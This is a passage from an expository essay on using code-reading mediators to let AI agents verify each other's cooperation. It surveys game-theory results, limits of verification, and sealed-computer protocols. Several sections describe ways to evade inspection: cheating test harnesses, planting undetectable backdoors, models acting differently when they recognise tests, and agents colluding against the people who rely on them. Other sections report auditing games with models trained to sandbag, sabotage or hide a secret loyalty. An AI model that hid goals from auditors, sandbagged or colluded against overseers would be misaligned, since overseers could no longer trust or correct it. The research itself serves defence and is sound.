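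In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) model a game in which each owner submits a policy that receives only a number measuring how different the two policies are. They suggest that a mediator could supply this number. They prove that, in two-player games, any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent can be made an equilibrium by some measure of difference, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1 and both players receive the same value. The measure has to be chosen well, since a number that never varies adds nothing to the original game.

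The proof constructs a number that works very much like a verdict. The number is 0 only when both owners have submitted the intended policies. Each of these policies plays its part of the intended outcome if the number is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. This construction can achieve the same range of outcomes as full access to code, including very unequal bargains.

A measure that reflects similarity is more restrictive. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They require the measure to treat the players alike, to be lowest for exact copies, and to meet a technical condition on high values. If a best equilibrium exists under these conditions, it gives both players the same payoff, since a player who was getting less could gain by copying the other's policy. A mediator that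 checks an agreed condition doesn't guarantee equal payoffs, because the parties can agree on a condition that favors one of them.

Similarity can also support cooperation when the signal is noisy. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Each policy cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most some threshold, and it perceives the true difference between the two thresholds plus a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one owner lowers their threshold by a small amount x, their policy cooperates less often by 2x, because its threshold is lower by x and the perceived difference is higher by x. The owner gains 2x from this but loses 3x because the opponent also perceives the larger difference and cooperates less often by x. Even a slight deviation therefore leaves the owner worse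 off, and no one has to set a cutoff between passing and failing.

Neural networks do not easily find such equilibria on their own. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, with the two networks taking turns learning to respond to each other. Across all 26 runs without pretraining, the networks generally converged to mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

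### Agents that cooperate without binding

The argument that a verdict fails if nothing binds the agents assumes that each agent takes the other's choice as given. But an agent may follow evidential decision theory and treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, model this with a number b, the probability that the other agent would make the same switch. With the payoffs used here, an agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 3(1 − b). This is less than the 2 it gets from continued mutual cooperation if b is above one third, so a moderately similar pair could cooperate without any guarantee. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because a correlation between two choices doesn't let one agent influence the other.

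Language models are divided as well. Kundu and colleagues told nine of them how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and sampled each decision ten times. Six always defected at a reported similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a reported similarity of 80%, its highest rate, and never at 100%.

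The basis of the score made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude still responded to it when they were told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised it as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Some models cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

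The researchers also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Scores based on moral reasoning or personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gains. This was slightly more than mediation recovered in the *CoopEval* experiments, although those experiments used different models. Scores based on a hard knowledge test led to almost universal defection.

An unbound verdict might therefore lead some current models to cooperate. This is a poor foundation for an agreement, because an agent that cooperates in response to random numbers would presumably also trust a worthless "yes". Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate agents, and expect that future models may examine the basis of a score more critically.

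Cooperation between agents is not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on them. They see a case for limiting what each of these agents can learn about the other.

### Disclosure without a mediator

Agents that can make binding commitments might also manage without a mediator by disclosing their secrets only to agents that have committed to using them as agreed. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), each player has private information, called its type, and chooses a commitment device. The device determines what the player does and to whom it reveals its type, and both can depend on the other players' devices.

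Their main theorem is that such devices can achieve, in equilibrium, any set of expected payoffs that meets two conditions:

1. The payoffs are feasible. Some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types and on a shared random signal, produces them.
2. The payoffs are interim individually rational. For each player, the others have a punishment that would leave that player no better off than the agreed payoff, whatever its type. The punishers may use their own types to coordinate but do not need to know the type of the player they punish.

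Disclosure must also be verifiable, so that players can withhold their type but cannot fake it. Conversely, every equilibrium of such a game meets both conditions.

In the equilibrium, each device reveals its owner's type only to players who have chosen the prescribed device. If every player has chosen it, they carry out the joint plan. If one player has not, the others share their types with each other but not with that player, and carry out the punishment. Each device checks which devices the other players chose, not what those devices decide. This avoids circularity in the same way that checking a program's response to a verdict does.

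The theorem covers all efficient outcomes, meaning those where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Mediators that rely on unverified reports cannot always achieve these outcomes because they must give the players no reason to lie, a restriction that verification removes.

Recognising only the prescribed devices is as brittle as Tennenholtz's exact-copy test. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that checks the other programs' decisions. To avoid an endless loop of programs checking each other, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. This leaves it slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, a player could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

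Showing a rival the source code of one's device may also reveal the private information stored with it. The researchers suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but can report only what their devices have decided to do and disclose. The researchers don't count the box as a mediator because it makes no judgements, but it must keep secrets as well as a mediator would.

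In their motivating example, two countries dispute a territory, and one does not know whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country could admit inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Even a strong country may therefore refuse, and if its rival thinks strength unlikely enough, the result is war. A mediator that reported only "strong" or "weak" would reveal the army's strength without exposing the weak point.

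### When hiding information keeps the peace

In that example, the mediator hides something irrelevant to the bargain. Hiding part of what the parties most want to know can sometimes help too. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two players who dispute a prize. Each knows whether it is strong or weak but not whether the other is, and fighting destroys part of the prize. A strong player does better by fighting a weak one than by accepting an equal split, but prefers an equal split to fighting another strong player.

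The mediator collects a confidential report from each side. It then either proposes a division, which both sides are free to reject, or gives up, in which case they fight. Two weak players always get an equal split. When one is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes a larger share for the strong one and sometimes an equal split. Two strong players may also get an equal split, so a strong player that receives this offer can't tell whether its opponent is weak, and therefore accepts.

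Hörner and colleagues prove that this mediator prevents as much conflict as an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions. It also prevents more conflict than one or two rounds of direct talks when fighting is destructive enough or the players are uncertain enough about each other's strength. A weak player risks less by admitting weakness to the mediator in confidence than by admitting it to its opponent, so the mediator can keep the players honest while threatening conflict less often.

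The result depends on the mediator sometimes making no offer when both players claim to be strong, because otherwise weak players would claim strength too. It also depends on what the players are uncertain about. In earlier work, Fey and Ramsay found no advantage to mediation over direct talks when players are unsure about each other's costs of fighting but not about who would win.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory with 144 participants, mostly students, in 12 sessions. Pairs divided 100 points. If they failed to agree, only 70 remained. A strong player took all 70 from a weak one, and equally matched players got 35 each. In one condition, the players exchanged messages about their strength before making demands. In another, they sent the messages to a computer that followed the optimal plan, which remained on display throughout.

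When half of the players were strong, the computer proposed a 50–50 split if both players reported being weak. If only one reported being strong, it proposed giving that player 70 with probability 5/8 and otherwise proposed 50–50. If both reported being strong, it proposed 50–50 half the time and otherwise gave up. When only a third of the players were strong, the optimal plan hid nothing from players about their opponents and gave up more often.

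| | Half of players strong | A third of players strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players admitting weakness, direct messages | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players admitting weakness, computer mediator | 57% | 64% |
| Agreement, direct messages | 57% | 49% |
| Agreement, computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Agreement predicted with the mediator | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as predicted, but did not increase agreement. When half of the players were strong, those who had truthfully reported their strength rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

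Under the plan, if everyone is honest, a strong player that receives a 50–50 proposal has a 4/7 chance of facing a strong opponent and a 3/7 chance of facing a weak one. Fighting then yields 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, the same as accepting. Casella and colleagues prove that if the player expects any lying at all, it does better to reject the proposal. Even with complete honesty, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players always reject it.

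Inspecting code would prevent the agents from lying about their strength, but if the mediator sometimes mistook weak agents for strong ones, a strong agent would have the same reason to reject an equal split as if weak agents had lied. A plan that hides nothing may therefore be better. Casella and colleagues calculate that, when half of the players are strong, the best such plan should lead to agreement 80% of the time. Hiding the opponent's strength adds only 7.5 percentage points in theory, and makes the arrangement sensitive to small errors. The simple verdict game tolerates more error, since deterrence can still work there with a false-pass rate of 0.6.

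### How much a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if "could not decide" is a third possible result. The average is lower when the result is predictable. If 90% of pairs pass, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, although a "no" reveals more than a "yes" because it is rarer. The limit applies to each verdict, so a series of verdicts can reveal more in total.

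The number of bits a verdict reveals doesn't measure their value. In the inspection example, the country's weak point is in one of two equally likely places, so its location is a one-bit secret. A mediator that answered "Is the weak point in the north?" would stay within the limit and still reveal the secret. Protection therefore depends mainly on which condition the mediator checks.

What an owner learns from a "no" also depends on the owner's own code. If the mediator makes no mistakes and gives one verdict for the pair, an owner with a compliant program can conclude that the other program failed. An owner whose own program fails learns nothing, because the verdict would have been "no" regardless of the other program.

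Giving each program a separate verdict removes this protection, because an owner could submit a worthless program and still learn whether a rival's code passes. Under a joint verdict, the owner has to submit compliant code to learn anything about the rival's, and with binding, that code will run. But outsiders can't tell from a joint "no" which side failed, so an honest owner can't use it to show that their own code passed. A joint verdict is better for two agents that only need to decide whether to cooperate with each other, while an owner who wants to build a reputation may prefer a separate one.

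With an imperfect mediator, even a compliant owner cannot be sure what a "no" means. Suppose the false-pass rate is 0.018 and the false-fail rate is 0.1. If half of all opponents are defectors, an opponent who gets a "no" has a 91% chance of being a defector. If only a tenth are, the chance falls to 52%, so nearly half of the "no" verdicts are false alarms. Defecting after a "no" is still the right response in a one-shot game, but punishing the other owner afterwards would often punish an innocent party.

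### What refusing inspection signals

An owner can also refuse to submit any code, and rivals will draw conclusions from that. Economists call the standard argument here unravelling. When people can prove how good their information is, those with the best information disclose it to avoid being taken for average. This lowers the average among those who stay silent, so the next best disclose too, and so on until silence signals the worst. By this argument, if a mediator is free and reveals nothing but its verdict, every owner whose code would pass submits it, so a refusal amounts to a "no".

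DiGiovanni and Clifton list several exceptions from the economic literature. Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly or if others aren't sure the silent party could disclose. It can also fail without either condition, as when the strong country keeps inspectors out to protect its weak point. An owner with compliant code may refuse inspection for similar reasons, since it might expose trade secrets or a security flaw.

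Refusing inspection looks more suspicious when the mediator is better at keeping secrets, because fewer owners of compliant code refuse for fear of leaks. Suppose a tenth of owners have defectors and all of them refuse, while a fifth of the owners with compliant code also refuse. An owner who refuses then has a 36% chance of having a defector. If a more discreet mediator cut the share of compliant owners who refuse to a fiftieth, that chance would rise to 85%.

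## What a mediator can establish by reading code

How often a mediator makes mistakes depends largely on what the parties ask it to check. The table ranks five kinds of agreed condition from easiest to hardest.

| Agreed condition | How the mediator checks it | How a cheat might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The two programs are identical | It compares the files | No way to cheat, if these files are the ones that run |
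| The program does not contain a listed component | It searches the file | Rewrite the component so that the search misses it |
| The program passes a set of tests | It runs the tests | Behave differently on other inputs |
| The program provably has some property, such as always defecting after a "no" | It checks a proof | Exploit a gap between the formal property and what the parties meant |
| The agent has no hostile goals | It looks for evidence in the agent's behaviour and inner workings | Hide the goal |

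Commercial software raises most of the same questions. In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith designed a protocol that lets a customer verify a supplier's program without seeing its source code. They listed 13 possible uses, none of which concerns what the supplier intends. These include looking for other companies' code, confirming that the program does not use certain algorithms, measuring how much of the program a test suite covers, and checking a formal proof.

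A mediator can always settle a question about the text of a program, such as whether two files match, but no method can determine what every program will do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none have. "Behaviour" here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input.

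No mediator can decide for every agent whether it will cooperate after a "yes". Given any program P, someone could write an agent that runs P, ignores the result and then cooperates. This agent cooperates only if P eventually stops, so a correct verdict on the agent would also reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

A mediator can still prove that a particular agent is safe despite the theorem. A ten-line program that cooperates after a "yes" and defects after a "no" is easy to check. Chaki and colleagues mention tools such as SLAM, which automatically checks Windows device drivers, and Terminator, which proves that particular programs stop. Neither tool contradicts Rice's or Turing's results, because neither has to succeed on every program. A mediator doesn't have to either, if it may answer "could not decide".

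A time limit also helps. A mediator can run an agent on a given input for a million steps and see whether it cooperates in that time, but no method can determine for every agent whether it will eventually cooperate.

Since owners choose how to write their agents, an honest owner can avoid the hard cases by submitting code that is easy to verify.

### Putting the burden of proof on the owner

The owner can submit the code together with a proof that it meets the agreed condition, so that the mediator only has to check the proof. Checking is routine even when finding the proof was very hard, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Chaki and colleagues place the burden of proof on the supplier in this way. The supplier can also include test cases, tool settings or a simplified model of the program to help with verification.

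An owner's hints about their program may make verification faster but must not influence the verdict, because the owner would gain from a false pass. If the mediator didn't check code that an owner had marked as unreachable, a dishonest owner could put the instruction to defect there. A sound mediator confirms each hint before relying on it, so a false hint can prevent a pass but can never produce one.

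An agent gains nothing by cheating as long as 3f ≤ 2(1 − g), where f is the mediator's false-pass rate and g is its false-fail rate. If the mediator passes only code with a valid proof, f is zero and the condition holds for any g. Such a mediator deters cheating even if it rejects most honest agents, although each rejected pair loses the gains from cooperating.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study a more flexible arrangement in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. An interactive proof of this kind has to meet two conditions:

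1. Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
2. Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

Here ε_c limits the false-fail rate and ε_s limits the false-pass rate. Hammond and Adam-Day require ε_c + ε_s < 1, so that true claims pass more often than false ones. Deterrence in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a stricter requirement, that f be at most two thirds of 1 − g. The limit on false passes must hold "whatever the prover does", because a cheat will use the most convincing false argument available.

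An owner with a proof still has reason to use a mediator rather than let the rival check the proof directly. As Chaki and colleagues point out, a proof of any interesting property explains how the program works, so publishing it would reveal much of what the owner wanted to protect.

### Searching for proofs on a budget

If the owner supplies no proof, the mediator can search for one. DupocBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, uses a bounded search. As Duclaux and colleagues define it, the search succeeds if a proof of at most k symbols exists, where k is the search budget. The search always ends because there are finitely many strings of at most k symbols, although trying them all would be impractical for any useful budget.

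When the search fails, the mediator learns only that no proof of that length exists. The claim may be false, or it may be true and have a longer proof.

Proving that a search for a proof has failed can take more symbols than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches, within a budget of k symbols, for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search cannot succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would have established something false. The program therefore defects. If every failed search had a certificate of failure that fitted within the same budget, this program's certificate would give a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, which is what the search failed to find. Some certificates must therefore exceed the budget.

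A mediator that reads code can wrongly fail a program that would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, CupodBot, and defects only if it finds one. It would cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot can only establish this by proving that the search fails. Whether that proof fits within DupocBot's budget depends on an open problem in logic. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

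A mediator with a much larger budget than the agents it inspects could avoid some of these failures. The owners can also avoid them by leaving proof searches out of their agents, since an agent that acts on a verdict doesn't need to search for proofs.

### Running the agent instead

Instead of searching for a proof, a mediator can simulate an agent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program does in that case. If an agent's only input is the verdict and it makes no random choices, the mediator can learn everything it needs by running the agent once with "yes" and once with "no". Most agents also receive messages, read the time or look things up, so no set of tests covers every situation, and an agent may notice that it is being tested.

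*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a test that a program can cheat. A tester is designed to cooperate only with programs that won't exploit a cooperator, so it checks how each program plays against one that always cooperates. A cheating program can defeat this test by calling its opponent with an empty input. A program that always cooperates ignores its input, so it answers as usual, but the tester crashes because the input contains no program to examine. The cheat cooperates if its opponent answers and defects if its opponent crashes, so it passes the test and then exploits the tester.

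The post's next inspector read the opponent's code instead. It edited a copy of the code, replacing the result of every simulation with "cooperate", and checked whether the edited program could still defect. It wrongly passed a program that cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with a program that always defects. The edit made the inspector look like such an opponent, so the edited program followed a branch that the original would never reach in the real game. Replacing only the simulations in which the opponent plays against the inspector itself fixed this case, but it required banning several ordinary programming techniques that could disguise such a simulation.

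Even a correct judgement about an agent's intentions can fail to predict its actions. In another example from the post, an agent simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. The inspector correctly judges that the agent would cooperate with anyone it expected to cooperate, but simulating the inspector takes more than a second, so the agent defects. The agreed condition should therefore specify what the agent does within the time and computing limits it will run under.

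Language models can also recognise tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models may suppress misbehaviour when they recognise a test, so a clean test record is no longer strong evidence of good behaviour. It proposes training a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in each, even if it has not done so.

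### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

A mediator that holds a neural network's weights cannot always tell whether the network contains a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could build in a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's decision by slightly altering the application. An agent's owner could use the same method to submit an agent that cooperates in every test and make it defect later.

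Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from one that the company trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They prove two kinds of result:

- If the inspector can only query the network, any classifier can hide a backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. No efficient inspector without the key can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ.
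- If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the researchers prove undetectability only for two simple methods of training networks on random features. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices or about hidden patterns in random graphs are hard, as most cryptographers believe. The cheat follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers.

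The second result is more troubling because a mediator reads weights, although these simple networks are very different from language models. If no efficient inspector can tell the two kinds of network apart, the mediator must pass both at almost the same rate, so f is almost equal to 1 − g. The condition for deterrence then becomes roughly 3f ≤ 2f, which can hold only if the mediator passes almost nothing.

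Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the guarantee to standard image classifiers, again under a hardness assumption.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a result in the other direction for attackers who can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the network to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. This helps a mediator little, because an owner who trains their own agent can do much more than change labels. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger from examples of it, which a mediator may not have.

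Dealing with a backdoor may be easier than detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser 2024) gives methods that provably remove or weaken some backdoors without finding them, if the network's task has a suitable mathematical structure. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to each input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. It also suggests having the trainer prove that they followed the agreed training method with random numbers they did not choose alone. This again puts the burden of proof on the owner, takes much more computing than ordinary training, and requires the parties to agree on a training method, which is difficult if the method is a trade secret.

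### Looking for planted objectives in language models

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not how often auditors would miss a hidden objective in practice. Researchers have studied this through auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a language model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

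Later auditing games have been harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

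Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a human researcher working with an automated auditor in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of their five models sabotaged the company's work, but the team had not trained them to hide it. The researcher had two hours to review the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations.

AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. An AI investigator examines each model, submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right.

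Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to serve one politician's interests, but only in conversations with users who held certain extreme views. The auditors could not see the weights, and what they knew ranged from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to the identity of the politician.

| Experiment | Auditors' access or knowledge | Result |
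|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Answers and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor and human | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs successful |
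| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best tool | 58.0% of runs successful |
| Lamerton and Roger | Politician unknown | 0% detection with fixed prompts |
| Lamerton and Roger | Politician known | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

The differences have a lot to do with how hard the other side tried to hide. A mediator should expect determined concealment, as in Taylor and colleagues' game. Before the auditors in that game could train the models, they missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly accused all three normal models. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the result shows that false fails can be as serious a problem as false passes.

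AuditBench's results can be roughly compared with the error rates at which a bargain still works. Its best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. In the standard game with a false-fail rate of 0.1, a false-pass rate of 0.42 would still deter cheating, since the limit is 0.6. For the models that were hardest to audit, the tools missed the behaviour 78% of the time on average, which is above the limit. Both rates are far above 0.018, the limit when half of opponents are defectors and an exploited agent loses 100. The benchmark contains no innocent models, so it doesn't measure false fails.

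Access to a model's inner workings helped less than one might expect. The best tool in AuditBench generated many varied prompts and needed no access to the weights. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that used internal activity did worse on average than chat alone. Internal access may be becoming more useful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with a method that shifts a model's internal activity towards honesty, compared with 42% to 44% without it. That test covered only models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and such models are easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

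Inspection also works better when the mediator knows what to look for. Using fixed prompts, Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew whom the model favoured, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. An automated check of the training data did identify examples that had taught the model this loyalty. The parties could therefore make inspection more effective by agreeing on a specific condition, such as "does not favour company X", and by submitting their training data as well as their weights.

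*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also requires knowing which behaviour to look for, but not what triggers it. The method briefly trains a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour learns to show it openly faster than one that doesn't. The method separated five models with hidden behaviours from matched controls, after ten prompting techniques had failed to do so.

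*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. Kane and colleagues offer some evidence that their results do carry over. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B occasionally claims to have run code it never ran. When they trained 5% of the parameters, this behaviour reached 64% of the level unrestricted training produced. Two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had not found in the model stayed at 0%. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and an owner who knew about it might train an agent to resist it.

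### Where formal verification stands

A proof would avoid the uncertainty of an audit, and proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their theory in the proof language Lean in about two months, with AI agents writing most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Lean checks every theorem, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the proofs. An owner could use the same approach to prove that an agent's code meets an agreed condition.

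Neural networks are hard to verify mainly because they have far too many possible inputs to check one by one, and because nobody knows how to express a condition such as "negotiates in good faith" in terms of weights. Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle, since a single pass through a network always finishes and a network of fixed size has only finitely many possible inputs. Verification tools can prove narrow properties of smaller networks, for example that no tiny change to a particular image will alter its label. Hammond and Adam-Day wrote in 2024 that traditional verification does not scale to the most powerful systems, and the 2026 audits of language models relied on tests rather than proofs.

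Owners can partly avoid this problem by putting the network inside a small conventional program that controls what it can do. The network might negotiate, while the outer program makes the final move, cooperating after a "yes" and defecting after a "no". A mediator can verify those few lines without understanding the network, and a backdoor in the network cannot change the move. The same design can enforce a spending limit. It cannot stop the network from lying during the negotiation, because the outer program would have to recognise a lie.

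### What "could not decide" should mean

Since no mediator can decide every case, the parties need to agree beforehand on what an undecided verdict means. When they are deciding whether to cooperate, it should count as a fail, as in the simple verdict game. Otherwise a cheat could submit code too complicated to analyse and be almost certain to pass.

If the mediator cannot reach a conclusion about one owner's code, that owner should bear the loss, since they chose how to write the code and can best supply a proof. A joint verdict makes this difficult because the other owner also loses the 2 they would have gained from cooperating. The mediator could reduce this loss by privately telling the responsible owner before announcing a final verdict, so that they could add a proof, simplify the code or pay for more computing time.

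The parties should limit the number of attempts, at least when the mediator relies on tests that can give wrong results. If each attempt by a cheat had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, ten attempts would give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. A mediator that only checks proofs can allow more attempts, since a false proof never passes.

An innocent owner can receive an undecided verdict, just as they can receive a mistaken "no", so an undecided verdict is weak grounds for later punishment. Suppose half of all owners have agents that defect, and these owners always make their code undecidable. If the mediator also fails to decide 40% of compliant programs, more than a quarter of the owners with undecided verdicts are innocent.

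A mediator that requires proof could almost never tell the parties whether an agent has hostile goals. The parties would do better to ask whether the agent passed a particular audit, which the mediator can answer, and then use the audit's error rates to decide how much to risk on the result.

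## Sealed computers that both parties control

A mediator holds both agents' code while inspecting it. Anyone who controls the computer it runs on could copy the code, alter the verdict or run a mediator the parties hadn't agreed on. Neither rival would accept the other's ordinary computer, and using a third party's computer would require both rivals to trust that third party.

A sealed computer divides control between the two parties, so neither can do these things alone. A 2007 design uses a locked server and standard cryptography, while newer designs use processors that encrypt their own memory.

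### A hostage in the supplier's plant

Chaki and colleagues call their 2007 design the amanat protocol, after the noble prisoners whom one party to a contract held as hostages. In the protocol, the customer places a trusted server in the supplier's plant, where it reads the source code and runs whatever checks the customer has ordered. The supplier censors every message the server sends and never lets it leave. The server takes the place of a human expert, who would not accept these terms.

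The customer buys a program in executable form, which a machine can run but a person can't easily read. The protocol has to ensure that the executable and the verdict come from the same source code (conformance) and that the customer learns nothing about that code beyond what the executable and the verdict contain or imply (secrecy).

The protocol relies on pairs of keys. Whoever holds a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures and encrypt messages that only the holder can read.

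| Key pair | Who has the private key | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Customer and server | Getting session keys to the server through the supplier's hands |
| Session | Customer and server | Signing the approved tools and the final certificate |
| One for each round | Server, which reveals it when the round ends | Locking away that round's random bits |

The protocol then runs as follows:

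1. The customer loads the master keys into the server. The parties install the server, and the supplier receives the public master key.
2. The parties agree on a verification tool and a compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable. The customer signs both tools and sends the private session key in encrypted form. Everything passes through the supplier, who checks the signatures, and the server refuses any tool the customer hasn't signed.
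3. The server generates random bits for each future round, encrypts them and sends them to the supplier.
4. The supplier submits the source code. The server compiles it and runs the verification tool, which writes two logs. The supplier's log can include sensitive details, such as an input that makes the program fail. The customer's log contains only the agreed verdicts and the properties they refer to.
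5. The server signs the executable and the customer's log together, using the random bits for that round. This signature is the certificate. The server sends the results to the supplier, along with the key that unlocks the random bits.
6. The supplier repeats the whole computation, confirms that the results match, and confirms that the certificate uses the random bits fixed in step 3. It then decides whether to forward the executable, the customer's log and the certificate.
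7. The customer checks the certificate.

Fixing the random bits early stops a dishonest server from leaking source code through its signatures. Secure signature schemes mix random bits into each signature. If the server could choose them after reading the source, it could pick bits that encode part of the code, and the supplier would see only a valid signature. But the supplier mustn't know the bits in advance, because that could help it forge certificates, so the server sends them encrypted and reveals each key only after use.

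The supplier's check in step 6 works only if the tools always give the same output for the same input. If a tool uses random numbers, the supplier submits them along with the source.

### What the two proofs assume

The proof of secrecy is one paragraph long and needs no cryptographic assumptions. The certificate depends only on the executable, the customer's log, the signing key and the random bits. The customer made the key and receives the executable and the log anyway. The server fixed the random bits before it saw the source. The certificate therefore can't reveal anything about the source beyond what the executable and the log already reveal.

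This assumes that the supplier controls every channel out of the server. The supplier can also delay messages to keep the server from signalling through their timing. Chaki and colleagues consider the argument's simplicity an advantage, because a supplier's managers have to believe it.

The proof of conformance is longer and assumes more. It assumes that the encryption reveals nothing useful about a message except its length, that nobody can forge a signature even after obtaining signatures on other messages of their choice, and that the supplier can use only efficient algorithms. Chaki and colleagues show that a supplier who could pass off a false certificate with more than negligible probability would have a general method for forging signatures, which contradicts the second assumption.

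The mathematics cannot guarantee that the private keys stay inside the server. If the supplier could open the machine and read them, it could sign anything. Chaki and colleagues suggest two hosting arrangements to prevent this:

- The server stands at the supplier's site in a sealed box. Regular inspections, an alarm or tamper-resistant hardware protect the seal.
- The server stands at a third party's site, with every cable running through a second machine that filters messages for the supplier. The third party only has to provide physical security, but the supplier has to let its source code leave the building in encrypted form.

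They consider the sealed box practical between businesses. The customer only has to check the seal after the verification and before using the software, so the supplier gains nothing by breaking it.

The certificate doesn't show that the supplier submitted its original source code. A supplier could remove the comments, replace every name with a random string and submit the result. A customer who may need the original later, for example in a lawsuit, can have the verification tool reject code that looks scrambled and add a hash of the source to the customer's log.

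The supplier can also hide failures. If it dislikes a verdict, it can revise the source and start another round without telling the customer. Each round uses up one set of random bits, so the parties could cap the number of attempts by limiting how many sets the server generates.

### When both sides have code to hide

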